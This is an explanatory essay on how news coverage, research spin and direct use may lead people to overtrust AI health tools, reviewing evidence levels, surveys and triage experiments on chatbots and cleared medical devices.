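# How news coverage shapes public overtrust in AI health tools

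## AI health tools, overtrust, and the path from study to headline

An AI health tool is software that uses artificial intelligence to give patients or clinicians medical or mental health information, diagnoses, risk estimates or support. Examples include programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan and chatbots that discuss a rash or a stressful week. Many of these tools do well at some tasks and poorly at others, and users often have no easy way to tell which tasks a tool does well. Overtrust means trusting a tool more than its performance justifies. News coverage is a suspected cause, because people may read a confident story about AI in medicine long before they use such a tool. Whether it is a cause depends on what the tools are, how researchers measure their performance, and what happens to a finding before it reaches the reader.

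### Four kinds of tool

The longest-established AI health tools are those that a regulator has cleared as medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public list of such devices had reached 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them. One well-known device from outside radiology is LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) includes it among the landmark clearances. Clinics buy devices like this, and patients rarely choose them for themselves.

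General chatbots differ in that anyone can use them. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, runs on a large language model (LLM), a kind of AI that generates text from patterns learned in training. It drafts emails and plans dinners, and it also answers health questions. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask it such questions each week.

Companies have begun to build consumer health services on these chatbots. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one that opened to US users in July 2026. It lets people connect their medical records and Apple Health data so that the chatbot can compare a new lab result with earlier ones or summarise what has changed since the last appointment. In early testing, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the special health area, so OpenAI now lets the chatbot use the connected records in ordinary conversations, with the user's permission.

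Therapy apps are apps or chatbots that people use for emotional support or psychological treatment. Some follow a script and others run on an LLM. Unpacked, a current example from the London company Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy (a structured talking treatment) for anxiety or depression, according to MedTech Dive. The patient talks to an AI voice agent by telephone, and a clinician oversees the service.

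Only the medical devices routinely go through a regulator's check before sale, and for most of them the check is light. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 took the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market and need not run a new clinical trial. As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses an LLM. Regulation depends heavily on what a maker says its product is for, and OpenAI says that its health service is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Most AI mental health tools also fall outside FDA regulation, and companies sell many of them as wellness apps, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*. Unpacked is part of a pilot in which the FDA waives authorisation before sale while companies gather data from patients. FDA's *Participant Selected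 for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the pilot's devices work. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should regulate devices built on generative AI, which includes LLMs.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, an essay by Yarza Navarro-Schär for the MIT AgeLab, draws on earlier research to define trust in an AI system as a user's readiness to depend on it and bear the risk of its errors, in the belief that it is capable and means well. Reliance means acting on the tool's output, and it can differ from trust. Someone who says in a survey that chatbots are untrustworthy may still follow one's advice at two in the morning when no doctor is available, while someone who says they trust chatbots a great deal may call the doctor anyway.

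Overtrust is trust above the level that a tool's performance at a given task justifies, and undertrust is trust below it. A user's trust is well calibrated when it roughly matches that performance. Yarza Navarro-Schär's example of overtrust is a Florida pastor who is suing OpenAI. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT repeatedly classed his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor, and he stayed at home until a severe pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) put him in intensive care. If the account is accurate, he overtrusted ChatGPT's answers and relied on them by staying at home. Undertrust is also harmful, because a person who dismisses a tool that would have helped goes without the help.

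Whether someone trusts a chatbot too much depends on the task in hand, as an invented case shows. Suppose Ana believes that a chatbot answers health questions correctly 85 times in 100. On Monday she asks it what "benign" means on a biopsy report. It answers questions like that correctly 98 times in 100, so she trusts it too little and perhaps wastes an hour checking. On Friday she asks whether the pain in her calf can wait until after the weekend. When people describe their own symptoms and ask how urgent they are, the same chatbot is right only 60 times in 100. Ana still expects it to be right 85 times in 100, so her trust is now 25 points too high. If a news story had told her that the chatbot scored 79% on an even mix of the two kinds of question, the figure would have been correct, but it would not have told her how reliable the chatbot was on either kind.

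Even when an AI tool's confidence is well calibrated, whether to act on its answer depends on how much harm an error would cause. Being right 98 times in 100 is ample for looking up the meaning of a word, but it may not be enough when the other two answers would each lead to a death.

### The ladder of evidence

To judge whether someone trusts an AI health tool too much, we need to know how well the tool performs. The evidence on performance ranges from tests that involve no patients, which are the weakest, to results from everyday use, which are the strongest.

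Exam questions and written cases are the lowest rung of evidence. Researchers give a model a question from a medical exam, or a paragraph about an invented patient, and mark the reply. OpenAI works this way with hundreds of physicians, who write realistic scenarios and a marking scheme for each. Such tests are easy to repeat and good for comparing models. They can show that a model has medical knowledge and applies it properly when given the relevant facts, but not what happens when a frightened person forgets to mention a swollen leg or draws the wrong conclusion from a sound answer. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that at the July launch briefing, a paediatrician in OpenAI's physician network said the company had to test situations that are "ambiguous, messy, noisy and underspecified". Physicians can make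 cases more realistic by writing in some of that mess, but the tests still don't involve real patients. At the same briefing, an OpenAI executive said that its latest models correctly sent people to emergency care more than 99% of the time. That figure came from the company's evaluations, so it doesn't measure how many ChatGPT users with an emergency reached a hospital.

In retrospective validation, researchers run a tool on old records of real patients whose outcomes they already know and count how often it was right. This gives some indication of the tool's accuracy on real scans and notes, but little indication of how it will perform on future patients. For example, a tool could do well on chest X-rays taken before the COVID-19 pandemic, even though none of them showed lungs altered by the virus (Medical Xpress, 2024). Old records also cannot show whether a doctor who saw the tool's output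 would have acted differently. Much of the evidence behind cleared devices is retrospective. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed 691 devices and could establish how the data had been collected for only 305, of which 252 had purely retrospective data.

External validation means testing a model on patients or sites other than those it was developed on, often using past records. It can catch a tool that relies on features of one hospital, such as its scanners or mix of patients, and performs worse elsewhere. The standard cautionary example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was already in wide use when outside researchers tested it. According to the summary in Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), *1,357 AI medical devices cleared,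 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. A good result at a second site suggests that a tool will work there and at similar sites, but it doesn't show whether using the tool makes anybody healthier.

To learn how an AI health tool affects the people who use it, researchers have to run a trial in which patients or clinicians use the tool, then track what they do and what happens to them. A randomised trial is best because chance decides who gets the tool, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the tool. Chatbots need to be tested with ordinary members of the public typing in their own words, since they will have to describe the symptom and decide what to do about the reply.

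Trials also have limits, most importantly in what they measure. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised devices to a registered trial. For 28 of the 34, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health. It was a direct health outcome, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function, for only three. The trials also often excluded pregnant women and people who did not speak English. Software changes quickly, so the version tested may no longer be in use by the time the results appear.

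Routine use, at the top, includes everyone, even the people whom trials exclude and those who ignore the instructions, and it includes the rare disasters that a study of 500 people would miss. An analysis that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite found that 6% of 950 authorised AI devices had been recalled, with nearly half of the recalls coming within a year of clearance. But routine use has no control group, and people who consult a chatbot differ from people who do not, so it is hard to say what would have happened otherwise. Even if every word of the Florida lawsuit is true, nobody can tell from it how often such things occur, or how often a chatbot has sent someone to hospital in time.

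Tools do not always go through the stages of evidence in order. Many people were using ChatGPT for health questions before anyone had run large trials of it with patients, and Unpacked will treat patients while Limbic collects the data. FDA clearance does not correspond to any one stage. A device cleared through 510(k) may have been tested in a randomised trial or only on old records, and readers cannot tell which from the words "FDA-cleared" in a news story.

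### From paper to reader

A research paper runs to thousands of words and includes caveats about the study's limits. Its authors condense it into an abstract of a few hundred words, the only part many people read. Their university, the journal or a company may then send journalists a press release. A reporter writes a news story from the release, the paper, interviews or a mix of these, and an editor often writes the headline. People then share the headline on social media, where many read nothing further. At each step the text gets shorter and the writer is usually further removed from the data. Shortening alone can make a claim sound stronger, because qualifications are the easiest words to cut.

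The paper by Abulibdeh and colleagues is a useful example, partly because its message is unflattering to AI. The researchers searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for evidence linked to each device, and found three devices with trials centred on patient outcomes. They acknowledge in the limitations section that they may have missed companies' private studies and that they did not search systematically for unregistered ones. This is a real concern because an earlier analysis, reported by MedTech Dive, used looser criteria and counted 148 devices with prospective testing, 22 of them in randomised trials. The abstract omits the limitation, and the title turns "we found three" into "3 actually tested". The trade site AuntMinnie ran the story as *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, and HealthDay opened its report with how few devices had been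 "evaluated for clinical effectiveness", a wider category than the one the researchers counted. None of these steps is outrageous, and the general point that good evidence on patient outcomes is scarce still holds. But a reader who saw only the headline would take the absence of a known trial as proof that no trial took place.

Spin and exaggeration can distort findings on the way from study to headline. Spin is any presentation of results that makes a treatment or tool look better than the data show, whatever the motive. Exaggeration is a claim in a press release or news story that is stronger than the claim in the paper behind it. Detecting spin requires comparing a text with the data, while detecting exaggeration requires comparing the press release or news story with the paper.

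Suppose a trial compares a therapy app with a leaflet. Depression, the main measure, improves equally in both groups, but the app's users sleep slightly better. The researchers open their abstract with the sleep result and call the app promising. This is spin, although every sentence may be true. A press officer who copies the abstract faithfully repeats the spin without adding exaggeration. An editor who then writes "App beats depression" exaggerates. Exaggeration can also occur without spin, as in HealthDay's wording, which made the evidence for the devices look somewhat thinner than the researchers had reported.

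The distinction matters when measuring spin, because comparing news stories only with papers will miss any spin that a story repeats word for word from an abstract. Some claims never appear in a paper. OpenAI's 99% figure for emergencies reached the public through a media briefing and a trade-press story. When a company publishes no paper, researchers have nothing to measure exaggeration against, and reporters need the company's data to check for spin.

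## Three accounts of why people overtrust AI health tools

Spin and exaggeration make a text misleading, but a misleading text leads readers to overtrust AI health tools only if they believe it. Critics and researchers disagree about how often that happens and who is responsible when it does.

A 2024 trial shows where the three accounts differ. It tested 50 doctors in two groups, one using ChatGPT Plus and the other using ordinary aids such as Google, according to ICT&Health's *ChatGPT outperformed doctors again?* (2024). Doctors with the chatbot scored 76% for diagnostic accuracy, those without it scored 74%, and the chatbot alone scored 92%. *AI in Medicine* (2025), a hostile essay on the episode, describes the headlines that followed, which used the 92% figure, as variations on "Chatbot beats doctors at diagnosis!" But the trial's main comparison was between the two groups of doctors,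 and the chatbot made little difference there.

Suppose a reader concludes from all this that ChatGPT is a better doctor than her own. On the newsroom account, journalists misled her by reporting the contest between AI and doctors instead of the more useful result. On the upstream account, the researchers had already framed their work as a contest, and the journalists passed it on. On the experience account, the headline hardly mattered, because a few clear and friendly answers from the chatbot would have convinced her anyway.

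### The newsroom account

According to this account, reporters take much of their material on AI from the companies that sell it, present it as a contest between machine and doctor, and leave out the technology's limits. Readers, who have few other sources of information, then believe what they read.

Rasmus Nielsen argues for the first step in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which he wrote as director of the Reuters Institute, a centre for research on journalism at Oxford. He draws on studies of AI coverage in general, including a British one in which nearly 60% of articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. He concludes that journalists often take claims about what AI can do at face value. He grants that some coverage is alarmist, with its pictures of killer robots, but thinks the research shows that coverage is mostly favourable.

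The argument about contests comes from *The AI doctor will see you now*, Bunz and Braghieri's (2022) study of three British and American newspapers. They often found stories in which AI outperformed or replaced the doctor, or appeared as a person. Besides objecting to inaccuracy, they argue that if a system is simply better than a doctor, there seems to be no reason to discuss where it fails or who should check it. They also cite research in which people expected more of a machine when they thought of it as human-like.

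One of their examples is a *Wall Street Journal* headline from the 1990s, "Computer 'Brain' Outperforms Doctors in Diagnosing Heart Attack Patients". The study behind it found that the program caught more heart attacks than the physicians, but its author concluded only that the program "may be a valuable aid". The headline reported the result without that caution, which is the pattern the newsroom account depends on.

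The last step is the weakest. KevinMD's *AI hype could undermine its real potential in health care* (2024) says it is "easy to see" how patients who keep reading such headlines may lose confidence in their clinicians, but that doesn't show that they do. Bunz and Braghieri rely on earlier research showing that framing can influence audiences, and they did not test readers themselves.

### The upstream account

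Holders of the upstream account accept that health news often exaggerates. They deny that journalists are the main source of the exaggeration.

The best-known version comes from a Cardiff University group that includes the psychologists Petroc Sumner and Christopher Chambers. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared papers, press releases and news stories, and found that most of the exaggeration was already in the universities' releases. The group argues that journalists rely on press releases because they have to produce more copy in less time, and that universities exaggerate in those releases because they are competing for attention. Since scientists normally approve a release before it goes out, the group assigns them most of the responsibility and warns against simply moving the blame from journalists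 to press officers. Sumner told National Geographic that many scientists would be "quite happy not to take responsibility".

Others use the Cardiff group's work to support broader claims than the group makes. The group makes a claim about where exaggeration enters health news, and says plainly that the effects of news on the public are complex. It also studied health research in general, years before ChatGPT.

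*Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature* (Boutron and Ravaud, 2018) places the origin further back, in the research paper itself. It reviews evidence that spin is common in the abstracts of trials whose main result was not statistically significant, and that spin in the news is related to spin in the abstract. Boutron and Ravaud think incentives explain the spin. They describe an experiment in which peer reviewers read two versions of a report that differed only in whether the result was positive. The reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, and they found more errors in the methods of the negative one, although the methods were identical. Researchers can learn from this without being dishonest, and Boutron and Ravaud stress that spin can be unconscious and that it is almost impossible to tell from a text whether it was.

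Reporters also have few strong studies of medical AI to cover. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*, a 2026 talk, cites a count of 4,609 papers on LLMs in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials, so a reporter covering only such trials would have had about one story every ten weeks. The talk attributes both hype and fear to the habit of using scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) in place of evidence from clinics.

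Companies can also reach the public through advertising. *Patient and Physician Exposure to Artificial Intelligence Hype*, a 2025 article, argues that corporate promotion now routinely reaches patients and doctors through means such as celebrity endorsements and polished videos. It argues that this repetition matters because people easily mistake familiar claims for true ones. If that is right, a patient could overtrust a tool without reading any news about it. However, the article does not measure patients' trust, and it calls for research on the effects of hype.

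Company announcements sometimes include caveats. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) use Microsoft's claims about an AI diagnostic system to argue for rules on how companies report and market such results. But they acknowledge that Microsoft called its technology "a complement to doctors" and said that it still needed validation in real clinics. Reporters could have included these caveats, so the newsroom account better fits stories that omitted them.

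### The experience account

The central claim of the experience account is that people come to trust AI health tools mostly by using them. The account combines research on chatbots, patients and social media, and no single author defends all of it.

The most direct support comes from an experiment reported in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). An LLM answered 150 medical questions from a telemedicine site. Four physicians judged the answers, and 44% were classed as low-accuracy. Members of the public who did not know the source of each answer rated the low-accuracy ones about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and were inclined to follow them. When asked to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, they were right about half the time.

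Because the readers did not know the source, what they had heard about AI, from the news or elsewhere, cannot easily explain their ratings. They were responding to the text itself, which strongly supports the experience account. But the experiment used an older model, and the doctors' answers were sometimes hasty and badly punctuated, so they were not hard to match. It also measured belief in an unlabelled answer, which is not quite the same as trust in an AI tool. Participants trusted an accurate AI answer more when they believed a doctor had given it.

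Style seems to matter outside medicine too. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) reports that people overestimated the accuracy of LLM answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Style may have a stronger effect with therapy chatbots. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes users who are amazed by a chatbot's fluency, give it a name and a gender, and start telling it about their distress.

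Poor access to care gives people another reason to use chatbots, though it explains their reliance better than their overtrust. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), about one in five people who used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and a similar share had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

Taschner, de Almeida and Orsi (2021), in *Revising the “Hype Pipeline” Model in Scientific Communication*, object that writers on hype usually focus on its producers, such as press offices and newspapers, and neglect how the public receives it. A model of hype that ends with news coverage leaves out what people do with a claim when they share it on social media.

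The boldest claim in the experience account is that news may now reduce trust. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 articles about psychiatric harm linked to chatbots. The articles described 36 cases and concentrated on the worst outcomes, especially suicide and hospitalisation, as the team explains in Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*. Such stories could frighten people away from tools that would help them, but the study did not examine readers, so whether the stories cause undertrust is still a guess.

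### What each account predicts

Many facts fit all three accounts. For instance, if glowing stories and trusting patients both became more common, we still would not know whether one had caused the other. The predictions on which the accounts differ are more useful.

If the newsroom account is right, stories should often contain stronger claims than the press releases behind them, and newspapers with different reporting habits should exaggerate the same release to different degrees. People who read more of this coverage should trust the tools more, even if they have never used one. Adding the limitations that a story left out should lower readers' trust.

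The upstream account predicts that different outlets will repeat the same overstatement, because they all worked from the same press release. Correcting the release should improve the stories even if newsrooms change nothing. In the health stories that the Cardiff group studied, outlets did depart from press releases to a broadly similar degree. Because the account also covers advertising, it predicts overtrust among people who see the promotions but skip the news.

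If the experience account is right, trust should rise after someone starts using a tool, whatever they have read, and changing the tool's answers should affect trust more than changing the stories about it. In KFF's poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it for health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. This fits the experience account, but people who already trust chatbots are also more likely to try them, and a news story may have persuaded them. Only a study that follows people from before their first use, or assigns use at random, could separate these explanations.

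### Five cruxes

The dispute turns on five questions, and the answer to each could change which account looks best.

1. Is there overtrust? If people trust these tools no more than they should, there is nothing for the accounts to explain. The evidence conflicts. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* cites American experiments in which patients trusted a physician less for using AI, and other studies in which the public split almost evenly between a human specialist and an AI clinic. Performance is also a moving target. Aged Care Insite reports that o1-preview, an OpenAI model several generations old by now, gave exact or nearly exact diagnoses in 88.6% of a set of published cases. Trust that was excessive in 2023 may be reasonable today for some tasks, although these were written cases and not patients.

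2. Is coverage too favourable? A count of positive stories cannot answer this, because a positive story about a tool that works is accurate. Researchers have to compare the stories with the tools' performance. Much of the research that Nielsen cites also predates the boom in chatbots, and covers AI in general.

3. Where does exaggeration enter? This question divides the newsroom account from the upstream one. Comparing documents helps, but it cannot settle the matter alone. As the Cardiff group points out, a press officer and a journalist might each exaggerate the same tempting result independently, without the journalist having read the release.

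4. Does coverage change what people believe? Both the newsroom account and the part of the upstream account that runs through the press need the answer to be yes. If readers shrug off what they read, it no longer matters for overtrust who wrote the exaggeration, though it still matters for honesty. There is some reason to expect an effect. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that American adults were more likely to trust medical AI in scenarios where it performed better or had FDA approval. The survey supplied those facts. Outside a survey, people have to learn them somewhere, and the news is one obvious place.

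5. Does coverage change what people do? Since reliance can differ from trust, evidence about belief cannot stand in for evidence about behaviour.

### Partial truths and different remedies

All three accounts can be partly true. A company might overstate a result, a newspaper might drop the remaining caveat, and a reader might try the chatbot out of curiosity and come to trust it because it writes well. In that case, the news would have led the reader to the chatbot, but the chatbot's writing would have created most of the trust. A survey taken afterwards would show that users trust chatbots and non-users do not, but it would not show the role of the news.

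The effects of news coverage can also cancel out. Admiring stories about diagnosis might raise trust in one kind of tool while stories about suicide lower it in another. A study that measured only trust in "AI in health" could then show no overall effect, even if both effects were large.

Each account points to a different remedy, so it matters which one carries the most weight. If newsrooms are the main problem, reporters should find sources outside the industry and state what a study could not show. If the problem starts before a story reaches reporters, better reporting addresses it late. The Cardiff group would start with press releases, partly because universities can change their own conduct more easily than that of independent newspapers. Boutron and Ravaud would train peer reviewers and have papers state their limitations in the abstract, which one medical journal already requires.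 Carvalho and colleagues would regulate companies' marketing.

None of this would much help someone who has never read a story about AI and trusts a chatbot because its answers sound right. The remedy for that person has to be in the product. Smyth found that people judged a model's accuracy better when explanations reflected the model's uncertainty. If someone uses a chatbot because they cannot afford a doctor, better calibration would help them recognise a doubtful answer, but they would still need somewhere else to take the question.

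## Does the public trust these tools too much?

To show that people overtrust a tool, researchers have to measure both how much people trust it and how well it performs, and polls measure only trust. The two measurements also come in different units. If 69% of a chatbot's users say they trust it and 80% of its answers are right, the first figure counts people and the second counts answers, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that users are too cautious. The best evidence comes from experiments that show people particular answers and record what they believe or decide. Polls can still show how many people take health questions to AI and what they do afterwards.

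### Use and stated trust

In five recent American surveys, between a quarter and about a third of adults said they use AI for health information. Two of the surveys come from KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a third, by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) reports a fourth, by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. West Health (2026), a nonprofit, ran the fifth with the polling company Gallup.

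| Source | Dates | Adults surveyed | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burke-Garcia | October 2025 | 1,096 | Used AI at least once to get health information | 27% |
| West Health | October to December 2025 | Over 5,500 | Used AI for physical or mental health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | 1,343 | Used AI for physical or mental health information or advice in the past year | 32% |
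| KFF | May 2026 | 2,480 | Uses AI for health information or advice at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever uses chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

These figures don't form a trend because the questions differ. Pew listed eight specific reasons, such as understanding lab results, and the list may have reminded people of uses they would otherwise forget. KFF's question about monthly use is a better guide to growth because KFF also has a figure for June 2024, when 17% used AI that often. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* also reports growth, with the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and older and among first-time users. All the surveys may miss some exposure. As KFF points out, many search engines now put AI summaries in their results, so people can read AI health information without looking for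 it.

The risk depends on what people ask. In the Pew survey, 22% of adults used chatbots to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor or other provider, so a professional had already seen the patient. But 25% used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. A wrong answer to either of those questions could lead someone who needs treatment to stay home.

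Poll results on trust in these tools depend heavily on whom pollsters ask and how. KFF's gap between users and non-users is almost as wide for mental health as for physical health. Among people who had used AI for mental health advice, 62% trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable information on the subject, compared with 16% of those who had not. Together, KFF's figures for physical health imply that about a third of all adults trust AI for health information.

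Survey results differ widely depending on the question. In April 2025, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 63% of Americans thought AI-generated health information was reliable, but 55% chose "somewhat reliable" and only 8% "very reliable". "Somewhat reliable" is a mild endorsement, and it may be accurate. In an earlier Pew survey covered by the trade site Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated the chatbots' health information extremely or very accurate, though nearly half said the tools were very convenient.

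Comparisons with doctors are more informative because they imply a standard of performance. In NORC's 2025 survey, 6% of adults trusted AI more than their own healthcare provider for health information, and another 15% trusted it just as much. When KFF asked users why they turned to AI, 18% said a major reason was that they felt the information was as reliable as a provider's, and 65% gave this as at least a minor reason. The question didn't separate tasks where that belief could be true, such as explaining a lab result, from tasks where it could be false, such as judging chest pain.

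People seem warier about emotional support. On depression, 36% of respondents in Pew Research Center's June survey thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who used them for support, 17% thought the reverse, and a third were not sure (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026).

### Whether users go on to see a clinician

In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who had used it for mental health advice, 42% said they followed up with a doctor or mental health professional. The mental health figure comes from 234 people and could be off by about eight points in either direction.

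Young adults are the most likely to ask a chatbot about their physical health and then not follow up with a doctor. Among all Americans aged 18 to 29, including those who never use AI, 21% had done this, about twice the share among older adults.

Not all of these people trust the tools too much. Someone who asks what a cholesterol reading means may have no need to call a doctor. In Gallup's survey with West Health, 14% of recent users said that AI information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Some of those visits were probably unnecessary, and skipping them saved patients time and money. Whether skipping the rest was dangerous depends on how often the advice was wrong and whether people could tell.

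### Telling good answers from bad ones

In the experiments on hidden authorship that support the experience account, Shekar and colleagues tested whether people could distinguish among doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers. They recruited 300 people, about 100 for each of three experiments, and took the AI answers from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. In the experiment most relevant to overtrust, participants judged 95% of the accurate AI answers, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers to be valid. Their average trustworthiness ratings on a five-point scale were 4.26 for the accurate AI answers, 4.06 for the low-accuracy ones and 3.85 for the doctors' answers. Participants were about equally inclined to follow all three kinds of answer.

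Two details of the method make this less alarming. An AI answer counted as low-accuracy if most of the four physicians who rated it replied "maybe" or worse when asked whether it was accurate, so an answer could fall into that group without any physician calling it wrong. The physicians also knew they were rating an AI. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing which was which, their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the two. The public's view that the AI was about as good as the doctors was therefore close to the view of physicians under the same conditions.

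A narrower finding holds despite these objections. The public trusted the answers that had raised physicians' doubts almost as much as the other answers. People may have judged the AI's average quality correctly and still been unable to tell which answers called for caution. Patients need to recognize those answers more than they need to judge average quality, because each patient acts on one answer at a time.

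Confidence doesn't seem to be a good sign of this ability. When Shekar and colleagues asked participants to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, participants were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. In May 2026, KFF found that 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false health information from AI chatbots. The share was 69% among people who used AI for health at least monthly and 51% among everyone else. *Health Misinformation Tracking Poll* (Presiado, Montero and colleagues, 2024) had found that 56% were *not* confident that they could tell true from false information from chatbots. The 2024 question was about chatbots in general, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but people seem to be growing more confident. Practice may have made them better at judging the information, or just more comfortable with it.

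### A chatbot alone and a person using one

People can go wrong with a chatbot in ways other than believing a bad answer. A trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, looked at the whole process. The researchers asked 1,298 members of the public to read medical scenarios, say what might be wrong and choose what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use either one of three chatbot models released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source the person liked.

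When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. On both measures, they did no better than people who used other sources.

For a patient, this difference matters more than a tendency to rate poor answers too highly. To benefit from a chatbot, a person has to describe the problem well enough, notice the important part of the reply and act on it. They can fail at any of these steps even when the model can produce the right answer. In the Oxford trial, users often left out details needed for a good answer, and in many conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition that the user then failed to report.

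The result also complicates the idea of calibration. Suppose a reader learns from an accurate news story that these models name a relevant condition 95% of the time. If she believes this, her trust matches the models' test score. But if she expects to be right 95% of the time when *she* uses one, she is about 60 percentage points too optimistic. The gap is smaller for the more urgent question of where to seek care, mainly because the models were not very good at answering it even on their own.

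Volunteers with an invented illness may take less care than people in real pain, so the trial could overstate the problem. But real patients can be frightened or confused, and they aren't given a clear description of their symptoms.

A German trial suggests that the trouble doesn't arise only in the conversation between user and tool. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each of 600 people one of 27 cases written by real patients who were deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and looking after themselves. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that asks a series of questions about symptoms, and chose again. The researchers had prepared the advice in advance, so participants did not chat with either tool.

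Ada's advice raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. ChatGPT's advice made no difference, with 54.8% of decisions correct beforehand and 54.2% afterwards. These participants could not have left anything out of their messages, so poor prompting cannot explain the result. The trial took place in March 2024, so it is weak evidence of how today's ChatGPT would do. It does show that a tool can improve people's decisions, and that the more famous tool is not necessarily the more helpful one.

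The participants did not trust the advice blindly, and they often ignored it when it was wrong. They also failed to benefit fully from good advice, since Ada by itself had solved 19 of the 27 cases, or about 70%. In separate interviews with 24 people, some said they generally mistrusted such tools or feared misdiagnosis, and some wanted the tools to show how certain their results were.

### Do better models remove the problem?

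Chatbots have improved since GPT-3 and GPT-4o, so an old finding of overtrust may no longer hold. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. LLMs were right in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. The two ranges overlap, so on that evidence a person could easily gain nothing by deferring to a chatbot.

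Newer models do better, at least on written cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 60 written cases. The models recommended an acceptable level of urgency about 80% of the time. This result isn't directly comparable with those of the older studies, because the cases were different and the marking scheme accepted either of two neighbouring answers for 24 of them. Developers have since released newer models.

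Fraile Navarro and colleagues were responding to a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than they required. Media coverage of the figure presented AI health tools as fundamentally unsafe for triage. But the figure came from 64 answers to only four cases, each in 16 versions, and the study made the chatbot pick a letter from A to D without letting it ask any questions.

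The answer format strongly affected the models' advice. In one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25. People who saw only one set of results would have considered these models dangerous or trusted them, depending on which set they saw.

However, free text didn't always help. On the original study's four emergency cases, the six newer models under-triaged 17% of the time in the exam format and 50% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in free text. In every one of those free-text failures, the model advised getting care the same day, which the marking scheme counted as too slow. Many free-text answers also told the patient to go to an emergency department if some further sign was present. A good doctor might say the same by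 phone, but the advice works only if the patient checks for the sign and understands what it means. No patients took part, so the tests couldn't measure how often patients would do both.

Even the answers that the marking scheme counted as correct were open to dispute. A physician reviewed a small sample of the models' answers, most of them chosen because they were hard to classify, and considered 20 of 23 clinically safe. For 15 of the most contested answers, the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the marking scheme's accepted range in only six cases. If clinicians disagree about what a patient should do, there is no exact level of performance to compare trust against, so claims that the public trusts these tools slightly too much or too little don't mean much.

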